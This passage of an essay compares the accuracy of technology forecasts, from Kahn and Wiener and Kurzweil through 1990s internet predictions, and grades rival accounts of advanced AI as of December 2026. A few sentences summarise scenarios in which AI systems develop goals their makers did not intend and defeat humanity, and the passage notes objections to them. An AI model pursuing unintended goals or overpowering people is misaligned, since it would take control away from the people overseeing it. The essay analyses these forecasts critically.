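Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser thinks it less plausible that they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, because they described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first hundred higher. He adds that their record is hard to judge because nobody polled other experts about the same innovations at the time.

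Paul Krugman graded the same list for his 1998 article and got a lower score, finding that "only about a third" of the hundred innovations had occurred. He was counting two and a half years before the deadline, which may explain a few of the missing ones. He was also arguing that technology had disappointed people, so he may have graded strictly. He found that none of the 25 less likely innovations had happened, though about four should have even at the lowest odds Kahn and Wiener implied.

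Krugman agreed with Albright's panel that Kahn and Wiener's successes were mainly in information processing. He also couldn't think of any important technology since 1967 that was missing from their list. Kahn and Wiener were therefore good at naming possible technologies but poor at judging how likely they were. Their list would have helped a reader avoid surprises in 2000, but an investor who backed every item would have lost money on most of them.

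### Seven per cent or 86 per cent

People disagree much more about Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expects technological progress to keep accelerating. His admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct, including 12 that were "essentially correct" but a year or two off. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one admirer had cited for this figure and judged 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. Including some arguable cases raises the result to 7 of 62, or 11%.

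Several groups of volunteers have also graded Kurzweil's predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 into 172 statements and asked people to rate them from "true" to "false". A later exercise did the same for his predictions about 2019, and Slashdot reported the results.

| Grader | Predictions | Counted as right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
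| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia | 7% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the predictions scored, but the second and third rows cover the same statements and are still 12 points apart. Different scoring rules probably explain most of the rest. The volunteers' figures include statements they called "weakly true", whereas Luu gave credit only for what Kurzweil had written and counted a near miss as a miss.

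Luu also objects to adding up all the volunteers' ratings, because many volunteers skipped statements. But the skipping seems to have made little difference. Armstrong got nearly the same result for the 2009 predictions when he gave each of the nine volunteers equal weight, and the 34 volunteers who graded the 2019 predictions rated an average of 91 of the 105 statements.

Luu prefers to average the ratings for each statement, and on that basis only 3 of the 105 round to "true". But averaging pulls results towards the middle. If 20 volunteers rate a statement 1 ("true") and 14 rate it 3 ("cannot decide"), its average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also reduces the share of "false" from 52% to about 30%. Luu's 3% for "true" therefore seems too low, though 24% may be too high.

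Luu graded other well-known futurists just as strictly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of one book, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Luu found most predictions by Alvin Toffler, co-author of the "Magna Carta", too vague to score, and wrote that he had "an incredible knack" for naming trends just before they stopped.

At the other extreme, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets. Luu says Caplan mostly waits for somebody to make a rash claim and then takes the safe side. His record shows that a hit rate means little unless one knows how hard the forecasts were. Luu makes a similar point about Kurzweil, whose few correct predictions tended to be dull, such as his prediction that no giant economic collapse would stop growth.

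Luu also looked briefly at pessimists, including Paul Ehrlich, who lost the bet to Simon, and found them no more accurate than the optimists. In 1968 Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he later changed this to "1970s and 1980s". Luu describes the check as informal, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that pessimists are generally more realistic.

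All these disagreements also apply to the eight cases. Of the 15 dated claims in "The Long Boom", 20% were right, or 40% if late ones count and 60% if partly right ones count too. None of these figures is the article's true accuracy. The verdicts on the eight cases also did not come from a panel, and another careful grader would surely change some of them. Comparing Schwartz and Leyden's 20% with Albright's 45% or Luu's 7% is therefore unwise. It is safer to compare forecasters whom one person graded by one rule, as long as the gap is large.

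Better grading procedures would help. Luu reports that Arb Research, a consultancy that graded predictions by three science-fiction writers, offered a bounty to anyone who found a wrong grade. But a bounty does not make a vague forecast easier to grade. Luu found that Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a passage made up entirely of questions about computers in professional sport.

### Tetlock's experts

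The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided much of this trouble by writing the questions himself, before anyone knew the answers. From the mid-1980s to 2003 he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each. He gathered more than 80,000 probabilities and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

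With probabilities, Tetlock could measure both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. He also compared the experts with proper baselines. They did only slightly better than someone who gives each outcome a one-in-three chance, worse than simple rules that extended recent trends, and much worse than the best statistical models. Like Wise, he found that specialists had little or no advantage over well-informed people from other fields. The experts whom journalists consulted most often tended to be more overconfident, which is another reason to distrust a sample of famous forecasts.

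Left-wing and right-wing experts did about equally well, as did optimists and pessimists. Their style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock called the two main styles "hedgehog" and "fox", terms he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big theory and confidently extend it to new subjects. Foxes draw on several theories, notice where these conflict, and admit mistakes more readily. The foxes were better calibrated and more accurate. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough there to explain away facts that didn't fit their theory.

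This advantage was limited, since even the foxes were less accurate than the statistical models. Hedgehogs objected that some of their forecasts had been nearly right or merely early. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for such forecasts, which narrowed the gap with the foxes but closed it only under very generous rules.

Luu reached a similar view from quite different material, finding that futurists who applied one or a few big ideas to everything did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct. Luu reports having written nearly all of the assessment before reading other people's evaluations of forecasting methods. The agreement is encouraging, but Luu already knew how each futurist had scored when describing their style, which makes it easy to find a pattern, whereas Tetlock measured style with a questionnaire.

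Caplan, the economist with the perfect betting record, replied in 2007 that Tetlock had been unfair to experts. Tetlock had deliberately left out questions they would find too easy, so his study could not show how much more they knew than the public. This is a good objection to the popular summary that experts do no better than chance, but it is weaker against the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, who answered the same kinds of questions.

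Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues found a small group of volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, who stayed unusually accurate from year to year. But most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year. In his earlier study, as Luu quotes him, experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and most of the 1990s forecasts about the internet looked further ahead than that. Luu replies that predicting whether computers will keep getting smaller and faster is easier than answering many of Tetlock's questions, which is consistent with the 80% accuracy Albright reported for computing forecasts.

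In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues tested much longer forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help even over decades, but only on some subjects. The researchers chose both subjects because they change slowly, so the result is less informative about a network that was doubling in size every year.

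## Which ways of reasoning did well

Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking mattered more than their politics or their optimism. The eight cases allow a rough comparison of thinking styles in predictions about the internet. Each fraction in the table is the number of claims that came true, on time or late, out of those clear enough to score.

| Forecaster | Main way of reasoning | Technology and use | Effects | Wording |
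| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stoll | Present defects | 3 of 9 | 0 of 1 | Very confident |
| Metcalfe | A bottleneck with fixed supply | 1 of 9 | None | Very confident, with a date |
| Negroponte | A cost trend | 5 of 9 | 0 of 2 | Confident, with some hedges |
| Gates | A cost trend | 5 of 8 | 0 of 1 | Confident, with few dates |
| Barlow | A property of the technology | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Absolute |
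| May | A property of the technology | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Very confident |
| Dyson and colleagues | A property of the technology | None | 1 of 4 | Very confident |
| Lessig | Who would gain | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | Confident, with few dates |
| Hall | Who would gain | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | Confident, but conditional |
| Rheingold | Who would gain | 4 of 4 | None | Cautious |
| Arthur | A conditional model | None | 1 of 2 | Measured |
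| Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson | A conditional model | None | None | Cautious |
| Schwartz and Leyden | One large story | 6 of 11 | 0 of 4 | Exact dates, but called a scenario |
| Krugman | Past and present disappointments | 0 of 1 | 1 of 6 | Very confident |
| Sale | One large story | None | 0 of 3 | Staked $1,000 |

Stoll made one claim about effects, that networks isolate people, and it was partly right. Negroponte made two, which are his hopeful predictions, and Krugman made six, including some about inflation and oil.

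The table can't reliably rank the methods, because anyone who sorts these forecasters into styles already knows who was right, and most of them reasoned in more than one way. Moving May to "who would gain", for example, would leave "a property of the technology" with no hits on technology and use. The forecasters' arguments are more informative, because they published them before the results were known and readers can look for the step that failed.

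Barlow, Metcalfe and Sale were among the most certain forecasters, and one of their 16 scored predictions was right. Rheingold was among the most cautious, and all four of his were right. But he worded his boldest ideas, about democracy and corporate control, too carefully for anyone to score, which makes his record look better than it is.

### Trends, defects and bottlenecks

Gates's pocket computer was the most successful prediction made by extending a trend. The price of computing had fallen for decades, and engineers could explain why. Trends are much less reliable when no one can explain them. Luu gives the example of Kurzweil, who wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. In the United States, it was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually. The worldwide figure was 0.3, mostly because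 fewer people were dying unusually young, a source of growth that eventually runs out.

Negroponte's forecast of a billion users by 2000 failed for a similar reason, since the first users were the easiest to connect.

Even a well-understood trend supports claims only about the thing it measures. According to Luu, the business writer Patrick Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. In March 1995 *Wired* quoted Greg Blonder as expecting computers to "match our intelligence by 2008" (collected in Edge's *Predicting the Present, First Five Years of Wired*, 2010). Chips kept improving, but no computer in 2008 came close to matching human intelligence.

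Some of the credit for forecasts about chips also belongs to the chip industry. Luu recalls that it published a roadmap of expected progress and that companies raced to beat it. Because the roadmap was partly a target, forecasting from it took less foresight than predicting something nobody was directing.

A larger sample supports the use of trends. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine forecast attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but more of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. That fits Negroponte, who was right but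 late about three products.

They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect things too late as too soon. In the 1990s cases, forecasters appear to have mostly expected things too soon, but this is partly an effect of the verdict scale. The scale has a verdict for predictions that came true late, but it counts those that came true early, such as Intel's billion-transistor chip, as right.

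Stoll and Metcalfe both assumed that whatever was bad or scarce in 1995 would stay that way. Quartz concludes that the worst forecasters anchored on what technology could do at the time, while the best understood it well enough to reason from first principles. Stoll fits the description of the worst forecasters, but a lack of understanding doesn't explain the mistakes of Metcalfe, who understood networks better than almost anyone. It also doesn't explain why Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor at Microsoft, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning any significant market share. Luu points out that Ballmer's information was as good as that of the Microsoft executives who had forecast so well a decade earlier.

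The right insiders are also hard to pick out in advance. Gates told *Wired* in 1994 that somebody trying to predict the PC revolution in 1980 "never would've come and seen me".

Arguing from a defect sometimes works. Stoll's remarks about harassment on Usenet are the best example, because the harassment came from the openness that people liked. According to Edge, Negroponte expected in December 1993 that within five years more than one in ten people would wear head-mounted computer displays on buses, trains and planes. Anyone who objected that the displays of 1993 were heavy and awkward would also have been right, in 1998 and for many years afterwards.

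An argument from a bottleneck also depends on whether anyone can supply more of the scarce thing. Metcalfe's worst prediction was about network capacity, which companies could buy more of. He did better on fast home connections, because local phone companies had little competition and were slow to provide them. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson started from a shortage of attention, which nobody can manufacture. Esther Dyson used the same shortage to predict that creators would compete for an audience. That shortage also supports Michael Schrage's forecast that advertising would be "rejuvenated", made in *Wired* in February 1994 and quoted by Edge.

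### From the technology to society

Barlow, Negroponte, and Dyson and colleagues each inferred a new kind of society from a property of the network. Barlow was the furthest off, reasoning that governments could not rule the network because it had no borders. Negroponte thought friendships across distance would weaken old loyalties, but in 2013 he was still calling nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet" (Long Now Foundation, 2013).

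Reasoning from a property of a technology is unreliable because the same property can support opposite conclusions. Dyson and colleagues thought cheap copying would break up big companies, while Arthur thought it would help the leading company pull further ahead. The method can still work. Arthur used it too, but he did better because he also worked out what buyers and sellers would do next.

May's forecast of anonymous criminal markets was the method's greatest success. It depended only on some people wanting what encryption offered. Forecasts about whole communities are harder, because their members want different things. Sobel and Grimmelmann argue in *No Mods, No Masters* that a digital world free from all human control is a mirage, because most content moderation isn't imposed on online communities by outsiders.

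Lessig, Rheingold and Hall asked who would gain from changing the network or using it differently. Rheingold therefore expected companies to collect data on their customers, and Lessig expected governments to use what businesses built. Even *Uncle Sam Wants Your Fitbit*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, accepts that governments learned to get their way by "applying enough pressure in just the right places".

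However, knowing who would gain from a change isn't enough to predict whether it will happen. Record companies wanted perfect control over copying, and Lessig wrongly expected them to get it. Negroponte expected tiny online payments, which would have benefited publishers, but readers never adopted them.

Lessig's record also shows how much a verdict can depend on its date. The magazine Cato Unbound held a debate on his book ten years after it came out. In *Code, Pessimism, and the Illusion of "Perfect Control"* (2009), Adam Thierer argued that Lessig's fears had not come true, since America Online had opened its closed service, copy protection had failed and piracy was rampant. Lessig replied in *Continuing the Work of Code* (2009) that his point had been about commerce helping to build a network that governments could regulate, and that his biggest fear in 1999 was that this was too obvious.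 Thierer probably had the stronger case in 2009. Age checks have since made Lessig's reply much stronger, though Thierer is still right about copying.

Arthur built conditional models, as did Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, setting out what follows if certain things are true. Arthur's most accurate prediction was about technology markets like search, where the leader pulled away. His expectation that a few networks would dominate online banking was less accurate. *Futurism's Track Record* recommends building quantitative models even if one doesn't believe the results, because critics can challenge and update each part separately. DeLong's failed forecast of continued productivity growth shows the benefit, because he wrote down its inputs and it is fairly easy to see which one was probably wrong.

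An "if" can also make a forecast worse, as the ten spoilers did for "The Long Boom".

### One large story

"The Long Boom" and Sale's book each told one story about where history was going, and both got their largest claims wrong. A single story encourages its author to assume that many things will move in the same direction at once. "The Long Boom" did better on technology, but its best predictions, such as the billion-transistor chip, came from trends that anyone could have extended without the story.

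In 2022 Peter Leyden tried again, predicting a "Long Boom Squared" for 2025 to 2050 and listing ten new spoilers, according to Karpf. Karpf found the technologies plausible but thought the forecast went badly wrong on social behaviour. Leyden wrote that American politics had tipped towards progressivism and that the era from Reagan to Trump had ended in 2020. Donald Trump won the presidency again in 2024. This is only one forecast, but Karpf criticised it before the result was known, so hindsight can't explain the criticism.

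Negroponte's account of a shift from atoms to bits is a counterexample. It was as sweeping as any of these stories, yet it led him to predict correctly that video shops would close. It failed when he applied it to nations, because nations don't exist to ship goods.

### The same forecaster on different subjects

Comparing each forecaster's claims about technology and use with their claims about effects avoids much of the trouble with reasoning styles, because it doesn't require classifying how they reasoned. Nine forecasters or teams in the table made scorable claims of both kinds. Together they were right, on time or late, on 22 of 45 claims about technology and use (49%) and 2 of 22 about effects (9%). Counting partly right claims raises these figures to 71% and 50%.

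Six of the nine did better on technology and use than on effects: Stoll, Negroponte, Gates, May, Hall, and Schwartz and Leyden. Lessig and Krugman did better on effects, and Barlow tied, with no full hits of either kind. Without Barlow, that is six out of eight. Eight coin tosses would give at least six heads about 14% of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

The results also depend on which claims are included. Negroponte's warnings about privacy and about competition from office workers in Asia came true, but he overstated his warning about automation. Adding these three claims raises the figure for effects to 4 of 25, or 16%.

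Fame could explain some of the gap, because people may remember Gates and Negroponte for the gadgets they got right. But Wise found a gap in the same direction in a much broader set of older forecasts, so this comparison holds up best against the objections. A forecast's accuracy seems to depend at least as much on the kind of claim as on who makes it.

Products may have been easier to predict than social effects because a product needs only enough buyers to succeed, and a forecaster can often see its price falling. Social effects depend on how voters, companies and governments respond, including to each other.

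### Utopians on technology, critics on society

The table allows a rough test of whether the decade's utopians were right about technology and its critics about society. The test counts Stoll, Metcalfe, Lessig, Hall, Krugman and Sale as critics, and leaves out Rheingold, Arthur, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, who don't fit either label well.

| | Technology and use | Effects | Effects, counting partly right |
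| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utopians | 18 of 32 (56%) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Critics | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The first half of the summary has some support, but the second half has very little. Neither group was often right about society, and a change of one claim would remove most of the difference between them.

Sale was wrong about society on all three of his measures. Krugman was wrong about productivity and inflation, and clearly right only about oil and food prices. Stoll was right that CD-ROMs would not replace teachers, a claim about technology.

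The digital divide doesn't fit the summary either. Critics who feared a lasting split in basic access were wrong about America. Foreign Policy's *Myths of the Global Information Village* (1997) predicted with certainty that people with Web access through their own computers would remain "for a long time only a fraction" of humanity. Half the world wasn't online by any means until about 2018, so this was a good forecast for two decades. The article went too far in adding that a global network through which all humankind shared knowledge would probably never exist. Negroponte was further off when he told Lasica in 1995 that a two-tier society "will not happen that way".

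Even the utopians' lead on technology may owe a lot to which critics became famous. Stoll and Metcalfe are well known because they were wrong, and retelling has made Stoll look worse. Boing Boing (2010) jokingly summarized him as arguing that hardware and software would "top out in the mid-90s". The Hustle later printed the joke as a quotation from Stoll.

Enthusiasts' mistakes about technology are easier to forget than critics' mistakes. In March 1997 *Wired* announced that "push media", which sends users material unrequested, was about to replace the web browser. According to the Long Now Foundation, the magazine later listed this among its five worst predictions, along with the death of commercial Web publishing. People who doubted push media were right, but hardly anyone quotes them.

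### Accuracy and usefulness

Karpf thinks that scoring such forecasts partly misses the point. He spent six weeks in the summer of 2018 reading all 25 years of *Wired*, noting how each period pictured the future and grouping articles by subject, such as journalism, politics or the economy. He wrote about what he found for the magazine's anniversary issue and later began a slower second reading.

In *What I'm looking for in the WIRED back catalog*, Karpf explains that he deliberately avoided Tetlock's approach of ranking forecasters. He argues that futurism is "never actually about accurately predicting the course of events", and that futurists want to influence events, raise money or give a warning. Tetlock's experts had told him something similar about their failed predictions, and Karpf thinks Tetlock should have taken them more seriously.

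Karpf looked for recurring blind spots and lists an almost religious faith in Moore's law, a failure to notice that the pace of change online had slowed, and too little attention to how fragile institutions are. He read every issue of *Wired*, so his evidence is less selective than a list of famous quotations. But he alone chose the themes, he covered only one magazine, and his method doesn't measure what share of predictions came true. A former *Wired* editor, responding to a later essay by Karpf, objected that critics overstate how optimistic the magazine was.

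Karpf is right that many forecasters wanted to change the future, as Barlow himself said. Accuracy still matters, because a forecast influences people mainly by persuading them that it is true, and they may lose something by acting on it.

Warnings are harder to judge, because people who heed a warning can make it false. Whether this excuses a failed warning depends on whether the people with the power to act heard it, whether it changed what they did, and whether the harm would otherwise have happened. Warnings about the ozone layer do well on all three tests, since governments acted on them and the damage would very likely have grown without the Montreal Protocol.

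Metcalfe's warning does well only on the first. People certainly heard it, as Lewis (1996) reported in *Netstorms* that there were already conferences on the subject. But the engineers who ran the network denied that they had needed it. Michael Dillon, replying in the same discussion as Jerry Scharf, pointed to the close contact that engineers, researchers and equipment makers already had through NANOG's meetings and mailing lists. Metcalfe didn't claim to have saved the internet either, and he said providers had not taken his advice to cooperate more.

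A warning can be worth heeding even when it will probably turn out wrong. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cost L, and a precaution costing C would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking, on average, if

p × L > C

A 10% chance of losing $1 billion justifies spending up to $100 million to prevent the loss. Nine out of ten such warnings would look wrong afterwards, even if nobody acted on them. Metcalfe made a small request, for more cooperation between providers, and a modest chance of serious outages would have justified it without nearly as much certainty as he expressed.

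Lessig wanted people to act early as well. Technology Liberation Front (2009) quotes the writer Tim Lee, who thought the internet would have turned out much the same whatever Congress had done in the previous decade. Lee concluded that it usually works well to wait for a technology to arrive and then debate whether to regulate it. Waiting is reasonable when people can undo the harm, as with badly designed copy protection, but it would have been poor advice about the ozone layer, because the chemicals that damage it stay in the air for decades.

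## What the record suggests for rival accounts of advanced AI

Tim Lee wanted people to wait for a technology to arrive before regulating it, while Lessig wanted them to act early. People now disagree in the same way about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The rival accounts of AI make claims about the technology, its use and its effects much like those made about the internet in the 1990s, so the old record suggests which parts of each account deserve more trust. It is a weaker guide to which account is right, because AI differs from the internet in some important ways.

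### Five accounts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario of rapid transformation. By March 2027, a fictional American company builds a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming job in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Hundreds of thousands of copies speed up the company's research, and the better systems that result speed it up further. By December 2027 the company has superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every mental task. Along the way, China steals a model, and the later systems have goals their makers did not intend.

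Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, describes a future of abundance in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The 2024 essay defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. Amodei wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and trials to finish, but he thinks most progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as gene editing, and that many more talented researchers could make at least ten times as many. He therefore expects 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

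Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Factory owners, for instance, had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers before electric motors paid off. They argue that AI methods may improve quickly, but organisations will rearrange their work around them only as fast as people can adapt.

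Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that engineers grow AI systems through training and cannot precisely choose the systems' goals. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that a superintelligence would want something that people don't, and they think it would be able to defeat humanity. They give no date, and they think the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, much as anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves.

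In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that chatbots string together likely words without understanding them, and that hype about AI helps companies replace workers and public services with poor imitations.

Most of these claims are too recent for a verdict, so the table gives their position in December 2026.

| Account | Claim | Kind | Date given | Position |
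| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid transformation | AI scores 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs | Technology | Mid-2025 | Missed, at 74.5% |
| Rapid transformation | The leading AI company earns $18 billion a year | Use | End of 2025 | Met, at about $20 billion |
| Rapid transformation | China starts to merge its AI companies' research | Effect | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
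| Rapid transformation | A superhuman coder exists | Technology | March 2027 | Open |
| Abundance | Powerful AI exists | Technology | "As early as 2026" | Met for mathematics, not for office work |
| Abundance | AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Effect | 2027 to 2031 | Open |
| Slow diffusion | AI does not clearly beat trained people at forecasting elections | Technology | None | Open |
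| Slow diffusion | Large economic effects take decades | Effect | None | Fits the data so far |
| Extinction | Superintelligence built with current methods kills everyone | Effect | None | Nobody has built one |
| Hollow promise | Chatbots do not understand what they write | Technology | None | Depends on the meaning of "understand" |
| Hollow promise | Employers use the hype to replace people with something worse | Effect | None | Some examples, but no good count |

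### Applying the 1990s comparison

Forecasters in the 1990s predicted technology and its use much better than its effects, and Amodei's confidence follows roughly the same order. He is less sure that AI can fix poverty than that it can speed up biology, and sees "no strong reason" to think it will favour democracy or peace. He avoids Barlow and Negroponte's mistake by acknowledging that the internet may have helped authoritarian governments, contrary to early hopes. But his boldest technology claims are about medicine, and Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were far more accurate for computing than for any other field. This is a reason to trust him less on curing cancer than on AI itself.

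*AI 2027* combines trend forecasts with a story about governments and spies. Its claims about coding are stronger because they come from measured trends. Its forecast about China has already proved wrong. The scenario also has many steps. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thinks it's worth working through specific ones even when each is unlikely. This is a fair defence of writing the scenario, but it gives no reason to expect the scenario to happen.

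Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations change slowly is close to a baseline forecast, and would have done well in the 1990s. Online shopping, for example, still accounts for under a fifth of American retail sales. Their claims that AI will never outperform people at certain tasks are riskier.

Yudkowsky and Soares reason from a property of the technology, as Barlow did. This method often failed in the 1990s, mostly because people responded in ways the forecaster had not considered. That record is only partly relevant here, because their argument depends less on how voters or customers respond. But the argument does assume that AI companies won't find a way to control what they train. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects instead that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" with many hidden assumptions for proof. One assumption is that an AI system consistently pursues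 a single goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find a jumble of humanlike motives. He still considers the danger real, because a system could become destructive in many other ways.

Bender and Hanna's social claims should be judged separately from their claims about what AI can do. The social claims rest on who would gain from the hype, a question that helped Rheingold make good predictions. These claims could be right even if Bender and Hanna have underestimated the technology.

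### What AI supposedly could not do

Between September and December 2026, AI solved several famous problems in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves the credit. In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved the same result without the outside force, with much help from AI. The Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI that month. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

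These proofs refute any claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already written, because nobody had written the answers. No theorem could settle the narrower claim that the models lack understanding, because that dispute is about what "understanding" means.

The mathematics also shows how Stoll's kind of argument from present defects can fail. Chatbots invent facts, but a computer can check a formal proof line by line and catch an invented step. In mathematics, engineers could therefore fix a defect that critics often treat as a permanent feature of the technology. The complaint remains stronger in history or law, where no such checker exists.

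The results for ordinary office work are quite different. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work as a research group. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

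This grading covers one small organisation with high standards, but it counts against the view that powerful AI in Amodei's full sense has already arrived. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define that prediction precisely enough to test, and gave it about a 6% chance. Concluding from Epoch AI's results that AI will never do this work would repeat Stoll's mistake, because employers would pay a great deal for a system that could do it.

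### Jobs and growth

*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei said repeatedly in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him in January 2026 as saying that AI "will disrupt" half of them over one to five years. The word "disrupt" makes the prediction much easier to fulfill than "eliminate" did. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei was changing his account again by May.

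The effect would be hard to miss if the original version came true. Suppose entry-level white-collar jobs are a tenth of all American jobs. Eliminating half of them would raise unemployment from about 4% to about 9% if none of the workers found other jobs. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled.

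Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss each month. The count omits hiring that companies decided against because of AI, and it includes layoffs that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would imply.

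American productivity growth, still about 2% a year, supports a similar conclusion. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha reports that Amodei considers sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year plausible. An economy growing that fast doubles in roughly four to seven years, compared with 12 in "The Long Boom". Amodei also sketches a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income in 5 to 10 years. Starting from about $2,000 per person, that rate gives roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year figure is close to China's income, even ignoring population growth.

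So far the data support slow diffusion, but they are weak evidence about 2031. Stoll's doubts about online shopping also looked sound for the first few years.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Few forecasters of the 1990s went back to grade their predictions. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project have graded theirs twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

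Part of that difference may come from the method. In the first grading, averaging over the individual predictions gave 75%, and 7 of the 15 were about computing power. The August grading dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among the worst misses, and the 2025 forecasts about computing power, which were mostly on pace. The net effect is unclear. The forecasters also chose what to measure and graded themselves.

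FutureSearch (2026), an outside group, offers some support. It had studied the scenario's models before publication and expected slower progress, but a year later its forecasters found many specific predictions "scarily close" to what had happened.

The early results don't follow the pattern of the 1990s. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about a technical test and slightly too cautious about revenue, which measures use. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a separate survey, whose respondents made the same two errors, underestimating the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

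Many newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that several of them compared the most likely year in the 2025 forecast with the output of a new model, which used Lifland's estimates by default. A fairer comparison uses medians, the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each give AGI a 50% chance. Both medians were already later than 2027 when the AI 2027 scenario came out, and they moved later over the next nine months.

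| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

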